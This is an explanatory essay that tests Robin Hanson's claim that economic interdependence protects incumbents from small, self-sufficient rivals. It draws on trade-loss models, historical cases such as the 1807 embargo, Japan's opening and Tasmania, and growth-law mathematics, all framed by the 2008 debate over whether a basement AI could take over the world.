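# Does economic interdependence protect incumbents from smaller, self-sufficient rivals?

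## The claim and its terms

Economic interdependence means that members of an economy rely on one another for inputs, customers or knowledge. Its opposite is self-sufficiency, or autarky, which means producing what one needs without trading with outsiders. In June 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued that when a better technology appears, competitors who do without one another displace one another more easily than competitors who rely on one another. Since the world economy has become more connected over time, a small group with a new method should find it harder to displace everyone else now than in the past.

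Hanson made the argument in *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to people who feared that an artificial intelligence built in somebody's basement might grow powerful enough within a few weeks to take over the world. If so, almost everything would depend on the goals of the first such machine. Hanson took what Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had described in 1993 as the outside view, which meant looking at how similar past cases turned out rather than trying to imagine how the machine would work. For a technology that might transform the whole economy, he counted perhaps four past cases: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.

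### Growth modes

Each of those arrivals began what Hanson calls a growth mode, a long period with a roughly steady growth rate. He described the three human modes for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same month.

| Growth mode | Began, roughly | Economy doubled every | Faster than the previous mode by | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
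| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

For most of this history, "the economy" in practice means the number of people. While nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, any new productive ability led to population growth, so population tracked output well. Wealth has grown faster than population only in the last century or two.

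Hanson (1998) got such numbers in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* by fitting curves to 54 data points on world output. He used the economic historian Bradford DeLong's estimates but replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones drawn largely from genetics. One version of the model added several exponential curves together. The version he preferred combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *a* governs how abruptly the new mode takes over. At *a* = 1 this is the plain sum. As *a* rises, the total gets closer to whichever mode is larger, so the switch is more sudden. When *a* is near zero, the switch is slow.

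Hanson's estimate of *a* was 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry. He interpreted the high value as substitution, since hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming released workers for industry and industrial technology then improved farming. These are relations between kinds of production, whereas the claim about interdependence concerns the groups of people who practise them.

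The sum gives the industrial mode a doubling time of 15 years, while the preferred version gives 6.3 years, with the world still partway through a slow changeover. This difference probably explains why Hanson's summaries differ. *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (Cato Unbound, 2006) puts each speed-up at more than a hundredfold, while his summary in IEEE Spectrum gives a range of 60 to 250. Hanson also tried a single accelerating curve, a hyperbola, in place of separate modes. Its average error was 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for the separate modes, though a hyperbola also has fewer parameters to adjust.

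Two features of the pattern bear on the takeover question. A new mode changes the rate of growth without directly giving anyone a great new capability, so its first users start only a little ahead. Each transition also took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Hanson estimated that if another transition followed the same pattern, it would take a few years at most, and the economy would end up doubling every week to month. He was less sure that it would happen than his printed article suggested, and he complained mildly on his blog that the magazine had changed the "may" in his last draft to "expect". He was still using the scheme in October 2022, when *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* gave much the same doubling times and attributed each speed-up to a better way of spreading innovations rather than of creating them.

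### Why the first movers might gain less each time

If growth can accelerate that much in a few years, whoever enters the new mode first could gain a large lead. Hanson calls this extra advantage transition inequality. In *History of Transition Inequality*, he compared past transitions by asking how much of the later population descended from the group that started each mode. By this measure, the advantage seemed to have shrunk with every transition. A day later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he tried to explain why and offered three contributing reasons.

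One concerns how many generations fit into a doubling of the economy. Hanson had covered the background earlier that month in *Natural Genocide*, a post on why most family lines die out. Suppose a disaster strikes a randomly chosen half of a population and kills half the people there, and descendants of the other half then fill the gap. A family living entirely in the stricken half shrinks to 1/2 of its former size, while one living entirely in the other half grows to 3/2. These average to 1, so a family's expected size stays the same. But a family that meets one of each ends up at 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4, so the typical family shrinks. Assuming a looser tie between family and place, Hanson estimated that ten such shocks halve the typical lineage, and that a hundred will probably wipe out one that began with a thousand members. Population growth can offset this decline. If the whole population doubles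 in the time that ten shocks take, the typical lineage keeps its size.

Advantages compound over generations in the same way. If a generation is 25 years, a doubling took 10,000 generations in the hunting era and 36 in the farming era, and takes less than one in the industrial era. Over one doubling in the hunting era, a group with 1 percent more surviving children per generation than its neighbours would have replaced them completely. Over one doubling in the farming era, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 relative to them, and in the industrial era it would grow by less than 1 percent.

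The argument assumes that a newcomer's head start, the time before others match its innovation, lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time. It also assumes that generations stay the same length, but a machine that can copy itself need not wait 25 years to do so. Hanson conceded that this reason is sensitive to changes in generation times, and he relied more on the other two, which he thought came from "relatively robust trends".

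The next reason is that people have become better at learning from strangers. A useful mutation spreads only as its carriers leave more offspring and crowd out everyone else, but a useful technique can also spread by imitation. Hanson noted that when farmers moved into new regions, many of the locals picked up the invaders' methods fast enough to survive, so farming took over without the first farmers displacing everyone else.

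Interdependence is the remaining reason, and Hanson gave it just three sentences. It is easy to confuse with imitation, because in both cases the newcomer's neighbours do better than one might expect. If a village invents a much better loom, its neighbours may imitate it by building their own, and the inventors then lose their edge. Interdependence helps the neighbours even if they never work out how to build one. The inventors keep their edge but still need wool, dye, food and buyers for their cloth, so the neighbours grow richer too by trading with them.

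Secrecy therefore prevents imitation but does not end interdependence. One reader of *Outside View of Singularity* objected that farming and industrial methods were hard to hide, whereas an AI's code is extremely difficult to reverse-engineer if its developer keeps it on a private server. This is an objection to the claim that information will be shared, and it does not directly address whether the developer needs customers and suppliers.

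Eight years later, Hanson explicitly drew this distinction between copying an innovation and complementing it through trade. His remarks appear in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, a set of notes by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then investigating risks from AI. In his view, prehistoric innovators sometimes won a decisive advantage because other groups could do neither. In practice, the two overlap. Hanson also held that Europeans had to trade with the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution, since other peoples were still superior in some areas, and that European innovations spread as a result. In that case, trade allowed partners to imitate the innovations as well as to profit without imitating them.

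Hanson's one example in 2008 was also the Industrial Revolution. Britain started it but, by his account, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders. He concluded that the "unit" of the Industrial Revolution had been Western Europe, and that as interdependence extends over larger areas, "smaller groups find it harder to displace others". For the next transition he expected moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

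In this example, interdependence protects people only as far as their economic ties extend. On this account, it sheltered France and Belgium from Britain but did much less for people without those ties, who lost ground to Western Europe as a bloc.

### Displacement of whom, and measured how

Displacement here means a large loss of share by an incumbent (the established economy, firm or population) to a newcomer, a smaller rival with a new method. An incumbent can be displaced while growing richer if the newcomer grows much faster. In this debate, share can be measured against three different totals.

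Hanson measured gains by counting descendants, and added in passing that Western Europeans had gained more in GDP, which is a share of output. But the discussion began with the fear that a machine would take over the world, which is about political control rather than descendants or output. A reader of *History of Transition Inequality* made this point in 2008, commenting that the inequalities that matter are those of power, however vague that notion is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

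The answer depends just as much on the unit of comparison, meaning whether one counts winners and losers by firm, country, trading bloc or continent. Western Europe and Britain illustrate both choices.

- **Same unit, different measure.** Western Europeans gained a factor of less than 2.5 in descendants after 1500, by Hanson's reckoning; their region's share of world output rose from about 23 percent in 1820 to 33 percent in 1913; and Europeans had conquered 84 percent of the globe by 1914.
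- **Same measure, different unit.** Between 1820 and 1913, while Western Europe's share of world output rose by ten percentage points, Britain's share of Western European output went only from about 23 to 25 percent.

The output shares come from estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the starting date matters a good deal. If the comparison starts in 1700, Britain's share of Western European output nearly doubles by 1913, from 13 to 25 percent. That is a bigger proportional rise than in Western Europe's share of world output, which grows from 22 to 33 percent. Maddison cautioned in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) that estimates for years before 1820 are less well documented and involve more conjecture.

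The figure for conquest comes from the economic historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* and includes colonies that had since become independent. It is a poor measure of what industry did for Europe, because the conquests began in 1492, long before there were factories, and Hoffman argues that the Industrial Revolution doesn't explain them. He credits military innovations, which he traces to Europe's political and economic history. A group's gain in territory can evidently be very different in scale from its gain in descendants or output, and can be achieved by other means.

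### What the claim requires

Hanson's three sentences leave the mechanism mostly unstated. For interdependence to protect an incumbent, at least three things have to be true.

The claim depends on self-sufficiency being a disadvantage. Hanson argued in a separate essay on autarky that a newcomer that cuts itself off has to forfeit much of what its new method would otherwise bring. If newcomers lost little by isolating themselves, any of them could do so, and the claim would cover only rivals that were already entangled.

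For interdependence to protect incumbents, the newcomer must also need partners for long enough. Incumbents' reliance on one another doesn't stop a rival that relies on none of them, and it gives them little protection if the rival buys from them for a year and then makes everything itself. Hanson openly accepted this condition in the 2016 conversation. A sudden takeover, according to Open Philanthropy's notes, requires an AI that "would not need to cooperate or trade with other actors in any domain", which he considered unlikely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's main opponent in the 2008 debate, considered it much more likely.

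Finally, the partners must share in the gains. Suppose a newcomer produces 10 units and the incumbents 90, and a new method adds 50 units. If the newcomer could capture all 50 alone, it would end with 60 units out of 150, or 40 percent of output. If it has to trade, and its partners obtain half of the gain, it ends with 35 units, or 23 percent. But the newcomer's need for partners does not determine how much of the gain they receive. If they bargain badly, or compete with one another to serve the newcomer, they might obtain only 5 of the 50 units, leaving the newcomer with 37 percent, nearly as much as if it had needed no partners.

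## What a self-sufficient competitor gives up

Hanson argued against self-sufficiency well before his 2008 posts, in his essay *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001). He was writing for fellow futurists, who he thought imagined future technologies as much more independent of the wider economy than they were likely to be. His examples included space colonies, refrigerator-sized factories and a "local singularity", in which one small group makes a run of sudden advances and grows big enough to take over everything.

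### The division of labour

Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small tribes whose members divided the work among themselves and made nearly everything they used. Then towns began to specialise and trade with their regions, and eventually with the world. Today a product may contain parts from several distant places, made with materials from still others. Hanson argued that the benefits of specialisation vastly outweigh the cost of all this transport, partly because specialists who work near one another are better at improving what they do. He credited this worldwide division of labour with making people rich.

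Hanson accepted that autarky is physically possible but doubted that many people would choose it, because of what they would have to give up. Technology makes small groups more capable over time whether or not they trade, but he thought the groups that trade would stay far ahead. A self-sufficient group may therefore be richer than any medieval kingdom and still be much poorer than if it traded.

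One of Hanson's examples shows why a breakthrough in a single area may not be enough. The engineer Eric Drexler had imagined general-purpose factories that would control matter atom by atom to build ordinary consumer goods from a design and a few chemicals. Hanson estimated that manufacturing took about 15 percent of GDP, and that the physical capital used in it took about 5 percent of GDP. Atomic control alone would only make that capital cheap, so it could save at most about 5 percent of GDP. To save the rest of the 15 percent, the factory would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors without human help.

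The essay doesn't estimate how much a group gives up overall by being self-sufficient. Much of it is about why futurists overlook interdependence. Hanson argues that human minds evolved in self-sufficient tribes, so people picture the future in the same way. Even if he is right, this is little evidence about whether a particular group could manage alone. When a reader of the first version compared a local singularity to a military coup, Hanson replied that he found the idea of a small lab taking over hard to take seriously. He agreed with the reader that technology advances too haltingly for that, but described this as his intuition.

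A commenter raised a better objection in 2008, when Hanson reposted parts of the essay during his debate with Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that the real worry was companies like Google, which take what they need from the rest of the world but keep some of their own tools private. Such a company gives up only the money it could have made by selling those tools. This limits Hanson's argument considerably, since a group loses the benefits of the division of labour mainly when it stops buying from others, either by choice or because others refuse to sell to it.

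### Why one excellent skill is not enough

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents a model that makes the problem of the single breakthrough more precise. Kremer named it after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and was destroyed by the failure of this one kind.

In the model, making a product takes *n* tasks. A worker's quality, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that worker's task. A quality of 0.9 could describe someone who ruins one item in ten, or someone who always leaves a flaw that takes 10 percent off the price. Leaving aside capital, expected output as a share of full output is the product of all the qualities:

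*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

If every task is done at 90 percent quality, a product that requires 10 tasks yields 35 percent of full output, and one that requires 50 yields about 0.5 percent. At 99 percent quality, the same products yield 90 and 61 percent.

Quantity cannot make up for quality within a single production chain. As Kremer put it, a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. It could open a second kitchen, but the food there would be no better.

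If a newcomer learns to do one of ten tasks perfectly and still does the others at 90 percent, its output rises from 35 to 39 percent of the maximum. If it instead buys the other nine tasks from specialists who work at 99 percent, its output rises to 91 percent. The relative gap is far larger with 50 tasks, where the newcomer reaches about 0.6 percent alone and 61 percent with the specialists.

In the model, excellent producers also gain the most from excellent partners. Improving one task adds more to output when the other tasks go well, so firms with highly skilled workers bid the most for more of them. A newcomer with an excellent method therefore loses more by working with poor suppliers than a mediocre firm would.

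Kremer wanted to explain why incomes differ so much between countries. In his model, workers of 95 percent quality produce 1.7 times as much as workers of 90 percent quality when there are ten tasks, and 15 times as much when there are fifty. Capital widens the gap because it is more profitable to give equipment to workers who waste less of it.

A self-sufficient group can reduce these losses in some ways. Kremer considered production in stages, where workers can spot a faulty item and avoid wasting more effort on it. One of Rembrandt's assistants might paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the work was acceptable. Kremer also showed that less skilled workforces choose technologies with fewer tasks. An isolated group would probably do the same, making simpler products rather than complicated ones of poor quality.

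More fundamentally, the model allows a group working alone to be good at every task. At 99.9 percent quality in all 50 tasks, it would get 95 percent of full output without any partners. Applying the model to self-sufficient groups therefore requires the further assumption that no small group can be excellent at everything. Machines that could make all their own inputs well would violate that assumption.

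### Putting a number on lost trade

Economists have a standard formula for what a country would lose if it stopped trading. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many apparently different models of trade lead to the same one:

income without trade ÷ income now = λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how strongly buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods when the cost of trading changes. (The original paper writes it as a negative number.) A high elasticity means domestic goods can easily replace foreign ones, so losing the foreign ones does little harm.

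The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simple model where each country makes one distinct good using only labour. Let *w* be the domestic wage, which is also the price of the domestic good, and *P* the average price of everything people buy. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between goods, the share of spending on the domestic good is

λ = (*w*/*P*)^(1−σ)

The ratio *w*/*P* is the real wage, or what a worker can buy. Solving for it gives λ^(1/(1−σ)). Without trade, people buy only the domestic good, so λ and the real wage are both 1. Dividing the real wage without trade by the real wage with trade gives the formula, with ε equal to σ − 1. In effect, the formula uses how much people spend on imports to measure how much they benefit from them.

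The same result holds in models with many firms of differing productivity if trade balances, profits are a constant share of revenue and import demand has a constant elasticity. Imports were 7 percent of total spending in the United States in 2000. With elasticities between 5 and 10, the range Arkolakis and colleagues took from earlier research, the country would have lost only 0.7 to 1.4 percent of its income by ending trade.

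The loss rises steeply as the domestic share falls. The table uses an elasticity of 5, and its last column also assumes that goods from other producers make up half of each producer's costs.

| Share of spending on own goods | Loss, simple formula | Loss, with intermediate goods |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 85% | 3% | 6% |
| 40% | 17% | 31% |
| 1% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.01% | 84% | 97% |

Intermediate goods, which firms buy to make other goods, enlarge the loss because higher costs pass from one producer to the next. If a country stops importing steel, its machines cost more, and so does everything those machines make, including steel. In the version by Arkolakis and colleagues with perfect competition, the exponent becomes 1/(εβ), where β is labour's share of production costs. When β is one half, the exponent doubles. The loss is larger still if firms also need intermediate goods to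 enter a market, because autarky then reduces the variety of products. With data for 2008, the estimated American loss rises from 1.8 percent in the simplest model to about 8 percent in one with many industries that buy from one another.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development, combines this multiplier with Kremer's idea that one weak link can spoil a whole production chain. Its model can generate 50-fold income differences between countries. Those differences come from productivity rather than autarky, but a country cut off from a critical input has the same kind of weak link.

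The simple formula is least reliable when an input has no good substitute. Its single elasticity of 5 implies that buyers can replace any missing import at moderate cost, which is wrong for some drugs, specialised machines and advanced computer chips.

Arkolakis and colleagues also give a version of the formula that lets each sector have its own elasticity. For example, a country might make everything at home except for one critical category, which accounts for 5 percent of its spending. It makes only a thousandth of that category itself. With an overall domestic share of 95 percent and an elasticity of 5, the simple formula puts the loss from autarky at 1 percent. If the elasticity for the critical category is 1, the sector version puts the loss at 29 percent. The sector version overstates the loss if people could do without the category, because it assumes they keep spending the same fraction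 of their income on it however expensive it becomes.

### The American embargo and the opening of Japan

Countries almost never give up trade completely, so economists rarely get to check such calculations. Two cases from the nineteenth century come close.

In December 1807, during the Napoleonic Wars, the United States banned its ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading American cargo. President Thomas Jefferson wanted to protect American ships from seizure and pressure Britain. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) used monthly prices and trade records to estimate the cost of the fourteen-month embargo.

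Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year. Imports fell by a smaller share, from $85 million to $45 million, partly because Congress let merchants bring home goods they had already bought abroad. Domestic prices of the main exports, such as cotton and tobacco, fell by about 27 percent, while import prices rose by about a third.

Irwin valued the trade of 1807 at embargo prices, which gave a gross loss of $47 million. He then subtracted tariff revenue, a small net transfer from abroad and rough allowances for people switching to other products. This left a loss of $33 million, or 4.9 percent of national output, with a plausible range of 4.2 to 5.5 percent. Exports and shipping earnings had been about 13 percent of output before the embargo. The estimate depends heavily on thin data. In a working paper four years earlier, Irwin (2001) had put the loss at 8 percent.

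Americans could replace some imports more easily than others. Philadelphia's workshops made more carpets, glass, soap and chemicals. But nearly half of all imports had been goods like sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which producers on the East Coast couldn't easily supply. One index of industrial production fell by 17 percent in 1808, entirely because industries that depended on trade, such as shipbuilding and flour refining, declined. Industries that competed with imports barely changed, although the index leaves out small workshops and households.

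The simple trade formula predicts a smaller loss than Irwin found. With imports at 12.5 percent of output and an elasticity of 5, it gives a loss of 2.6 percent, about half his figure, even though the embargo he studied still let some goods through. An elasticity of about 2.6 would match his figure, and we would expect a lower elasticity if people had little time to find substitutes. A longer embargo would have allowed more factories to open, as Irwin noted, so the annual loss might have fallen.

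Japan is the opposite case, since it began to trade after more than 200 years of near isolation. Foreign powers forced it to open its ports in 1859, and within seven years it had virtually free trade. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) asked how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with trade.

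Bernhofen and Brown took Japan's imports and exports for 1868–75, scaled them down to allow for economic growth, and valued them at prices from before Japan opened to trade. The excess of imports over exports at those prices gave an upper limit on the gain, because it leaves out any rise in costs as workers moved into export industries. They inferred that those costs did not rise steeply, since Japan more than doubled its raw silk production within ten years and the price of silk relative to rice, after almost tripling, settled about 50 percent above its level in the early 1850s. They concluded that the gain was at most 8 to 9 percent of GDP. Nobody had recorded Japan's GDP at the time, so they estimated it in two ways, by projecting forward from one region in 1840 and backward from national figures for 1878–82.

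About two-thirds of the measured gain came from woollen goods and muskets, which Japan could not make, or could not make well. The Japanese did not raise sheep, and their weapons technology had stagnated for two centuries after they learned about firearms from the Portuguese. Bernhofen and Brown had already shown in *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage* (2004) that Japan's trade as a whole followed the pattern economists expect, in which a country exports what was relatively cheap at home and imports what was relatively expensive.

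The economist Richard Huber had earlier suggested that opening to trade raised Japanese real income by as much as 65 percent. Bernhofen and Brown rejected this figure because Huber relied on the wages of urban workers and included years when Japan was already importing Western technology. To isolate the gains from exchanging goods, they chose a period before those imports became important. For competition, however, access to foreign technology may be the larger part of what an isolated economy gives up. Bernhofen and Brown thought that such dynamic effects probably mattered much more for national income than the gains they measured.

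Japan also shows that the income a country loses through isolation may be a poor measure of its political control. By this estimate, isolation cost Japan less than a tenth of its income, yet Japan could not prevent Western powers from opening its ports or dictating its tariffs.

### The importance of size

Both countries were large enough to do many things for themselves. Japan had roughly 31 million people, with its own farms, mines, textile producers and cities. It already had an extensive division of labour, and closing its borders left most of that intact. In a large modern economy such as the United States, which spends 93 percent of its money on domestic goods, most of the specialisation that makes people rich also takes place within the country.

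A town or a company is in a very different position. If a group produces 1 percent of world output and can trade freely, about 1 percent of what it buys comes from its own members. With an elasticity of 5, cutting itself off would leave it with 40 percent of its income, and it would have to become 2.5 times as productive at everything it makes to recover the loss. A group with a ten-thousandth of world output would have to become 6.3 times as productive, and one with a millionth, about 16 times. Even then, it would be richer if it used its new methods and kept trading.

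These figures apply the formula to groups far smaller than the countries economists devised it for. They depend on the assumption that the group could produce some version of everything it needs, at a cost that doesn't depend on scale. A thousand people cannot run a steel mill, an oil refinery and a medical school at the same time, so the true loss for a very small group could be nearly total.

The figures might also be too high, because they measure how well people live, and a rival that mainly wants to grow or gain power could do without many consumer goods. Americans missed coffee in 1808, but they did not need it to make guns or ships. A competitor with narrow aims has to replace only the inputs that its own production requires. If those include a complicated machine, however, it also has to replace the machine's parts, the tools for making them and the people who know how to use those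 tools.

### What isolated populations forget

Trade formulas treat a group's knowledge as fixed, but isolation may eventually erode that too. The best-known evidence comes from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people then known. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, counted about 24 items in their toolkit. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

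The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians once had more technology. They were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago and by 15 to 1 four thousand years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Warm, fitted clothing may have disappeared too, since people probably used some of the bone tools to make it. Over the same period, Tasmanians improved their stone tools slightly.

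Henrich, an anthropologist, built a model to explain how people could lose useful skills even though everyone tries to learn from the best. Each learner copies the most skilled person in the group. Most copies fall short, but now and then a learner surpasses the original through luck or experiment, and others can then copy the improved version. A larger group produces such learners more often. In each round, average skill changes by

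−*L* + *s*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, *L* is the usual loss in copying and *s* measures how widely the results vary. Skill improves when this is positive and declines when it is negative. If *L* is seven times *s*, a group needs about 600 learners to keep the skill at its present level. If *L* is nine times *s*, it needs about 4,500. A population can therefore keep or even improve its simple skills while losing the difficult ones, which fits the Tasmanian evidence.

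Contact with outsiders increases *N*, which includes everyone from whom people can learn. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the effects of population size and contact by comparing fishing and other marine foraging tools in ten island societies. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. The evidence that contact between islands also helped was weaker, as one might expect with only ten cases.

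Critics have challenged both the Tasmanian story and the general theory. Some doubt that Tasmanians ever gave up fishing, one of the most striking losses in the usual account. The old fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there. Henrich replied that this would not explain why later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones. He added that his model doesn't depend on fishing, and that even if Tasmanians had never fished, their failure to start would still be puzzling, since other peoples in cool coastal regions relied on it.

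In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues objected more broadly that the models rest on doubtful assumptions about how people learn, and that most studies of hunter-gatherers find no clear link between population and the number of tools. The risk of running out of food often predicts toolkits better than population does. People in harsh places need elaborate equipment, while people with reliable food may sensibly manage with less. Counting only a tribe's own members is a poor test of Henrich's model, though, because a small tribe with many neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners.

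Even if the theory is right, it describes losses over thousands of years among people who kept their knowledge in their heads. A modern group that cut itself off could take libraries and software with it. It might still lose skills that people learn mainly through practice, but it would probably feel the lack of supplies and new ideas long before it forgot much.

### Self-contained firms

Companies rarely try to be almost entirely self-sufficient, but some make much more for themselves than others. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, compared two American centres of the electronics industry. Silicon Valley in California and the Route 128 area around Boston had similar numbers of technology jobs in 1975. Over the next fifteen years, Silicon Valley added about 150,000, three times as many as Route 128.

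Saxenian attributed the difference to how companies in the two regions organised their work. The big companies around Route 128, such as Digital Equipment Corporation, designed and made many of their own components and discouraged employees from sharing information or leaving. Silicon Valley companies tended to specialise and buy other components from suppliers, often nearby. Their engineers often changed jobs and discussed technical problems with people at rival firms.

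Her most direct comparison was between two makers of workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers. Apollo Computer, in Massachusetts, pioneered the product in 1980 with its own operating system and some chips it designed itself. Sun Microsystems, which started in California two years later, used the widely available Unix system and standard parts. This let Sun release new models quickly and concentrate on the few things it did best. Sun overtook Apollo within about five years, and Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo in 1989.

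Other researchers have explained the regions' fortunes differently. Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg (1999) argued that what the regions made mattered more than how they were organised. Silicon Valley had specialised in semiconductors, which went into a growing range of products and gave rise to many new firms. Route 128 had specialised in minicomputers, which workstations and personal computers largely replaced. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson (1999) attributed Silicon Valley's job-hopping and exchange of ideas more to California law than to business culture. California generally prevents employers from enforcing agreements that bar departing staff from joining competitors, while Massachusetts courts enforced such agreements at the time.

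These explanations are hard to separate with only two regions to compare. Apollo and Sun are a closer match, since they made the same kind of product at the same time, but they are only one pair. Every company on Route 128 also bought materials and equipment from outside and sold to customers around the world, so none was self-sufficient in the way Tasmania was. The comparison therefore shows at most that making more in-house can slow a firm down when technology changes quickly.

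The case of Sun and Apollo also complicates Hanson's claim about who benefits. Sun, the smaller and later entrant, gained on Apollo by relying on other companies. Self-sufficiency was a handicap here, as Hanson would expect, but it hurt the established firm.

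## When growth depends on size and connections

Isolation harms incumbents and newcomers alike, so it doesn't explain why a large economy would be safe from a small rival with a better method. For the large economy to be safe, growth has to be easier for whoever is already big. Chemists studying the origin of life worked out the mathematics of this in the 1970s, when they asked which of several kinds of self-copying molecule would take over if they all used the same raw materials.

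### Growth laws and who survives

Suppose a population of size *x* grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p*

Here *k* measures how efficiently the population grows, and *p* sets how its growth depends on its size. Dividing by *x* gives the growth rate per unit, *kx*^(*p*−1). The population with the higher rate per unit gains share.

When *p* = 1, the members grow independently of one another. Growth is exponential, and the population with the higher *k* eventually wins from any starting size. Suppose a newcomer starts at 1 percent of the incumbent's size and grows at a continuous rate of 5 percent a year, while the incumbent grows at 4 percent. After *t* years, the newcomer's size relative to the incumbent's is 0.01 × e^(0.01*t*), which reaches 1 when *t* = ln(100)/0.01, or about 460 years. If it started at a ten-thousandth of the incumbent's size, it would need about 920 years.

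But the newcomer has to keep its advantage all that time. If the incumbent copied the new method after 50 years, the newcomer would have reached only 1.6 percent of the incumbent's size.

When *p* = 2, the members grow by helping one another. Two kinds of molecule that speed up each other's copying have to meet first, and doubling the numbers of both produces four times as many meetings. The growth rate per unit is now *kx*, which rises in proportion to size. This is hyperbolic growth. If the newcomer has size *y* and efficiency *k*′, it gains share only when

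*k*′*y* > *kx*, or *k*′/*k* > *x*/*y*

If the newcomer is 1 percent of the incumbent's size, *x*/*y* is 100, so it must be more than 100 times as efficient as the incumbent. If it falls short, its position gets worse, because the incumbent grows faster as it gets larger.

For example, an incumbent with 100 units that initially grows at 4 percent a year has a *k* of 0.0004. A newcomer with one unit and a *k* 25 percent higher initially grows at only 0.05 percent a year. According to the equation, size becomes infinite after 1/(*kx*) years, which is 25 years for the incumbent and 2,000 for the newcomer. Real populations run out of materials long before they become infinitely large, but by then the incumbent has used them.

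For other values of *p*, the newcomer's efficiency relative to the incumbent's has to exceed (*x*/*y*)^(*p*−1).

| *p* | Relative efficiency a newcomer needs, starting at 1% of the incumbent's size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |

When *p* is below 1, being small is an advantage, and competitors end up coexisting. According to *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012), when *p* = 1/2 the ratio between two competitors' final sizes is the square of the ratio between their efficiencies, so a competitor one-tenth as efficient as its rival survives at one-hundredth of the rival's size. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) lists the possible outcomes as summarized by the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith: survival of the fittest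 when *p* = 1, of the common when *p* is above 1, and of everybody when *p* is below 1.

### Hypercycles

The chemist Manfred Eigen introduced the best-known example of *p* = 2 in 1971. He called it a hypercycle, a loop of self-copying molecules in which each kind speeds up the copying of the next. Eigen wanted to explain how early life could have stored enough information to get started. Without enzymes, a molecule longer than about 100 bases (the letters of the genetic code) accumulates copying errors too quickly to preserve its sequence. Several short molecules could hold more information between them, provided none crowded out the others.

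Eigen and Peter Schuster developed the theory in a series of papers that included *The Hypercycle* (1978). It implies that the first hypercycle to become common would be almost impossible to replace. Schuster calls this "once-for-ever selection" in *The mathematics of Darwin's theory of evolution* and contrasts it with exponential growth, under which a fitter variant can always take over. This kind of selection would explain why living things share a single genetic code, even if a better code was possible.

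The chemical evidence for this is thin. Nobody had yet made a hypercycle in the laboratory when *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) reviewed the subject. The closest result was a cooperative network of RNA fragments, which did not form the required loop. By contrast, chemists have known about growth with *p* = 1/2 since the late 1980s. It occurs because short strands of DNA that copy themselves tend to stick to their own copies, and the paired strands stop working as templates.

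Mutual help doesn't guarantee hyperbolic growth, either. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, simulated two kinds of molecule that help copy each other on a grid with one molecule per square. When copying was slow, the molecules had time to spread out, and their numbers grew hyperbolically. When copying was fast, they formed a dense clump that could grow only at its edge, so growth per molecule fell as the clump got bigger. The molecules were equally interdependent in both cases, but only the hyperbolic growth would have kept out a better newcomer.

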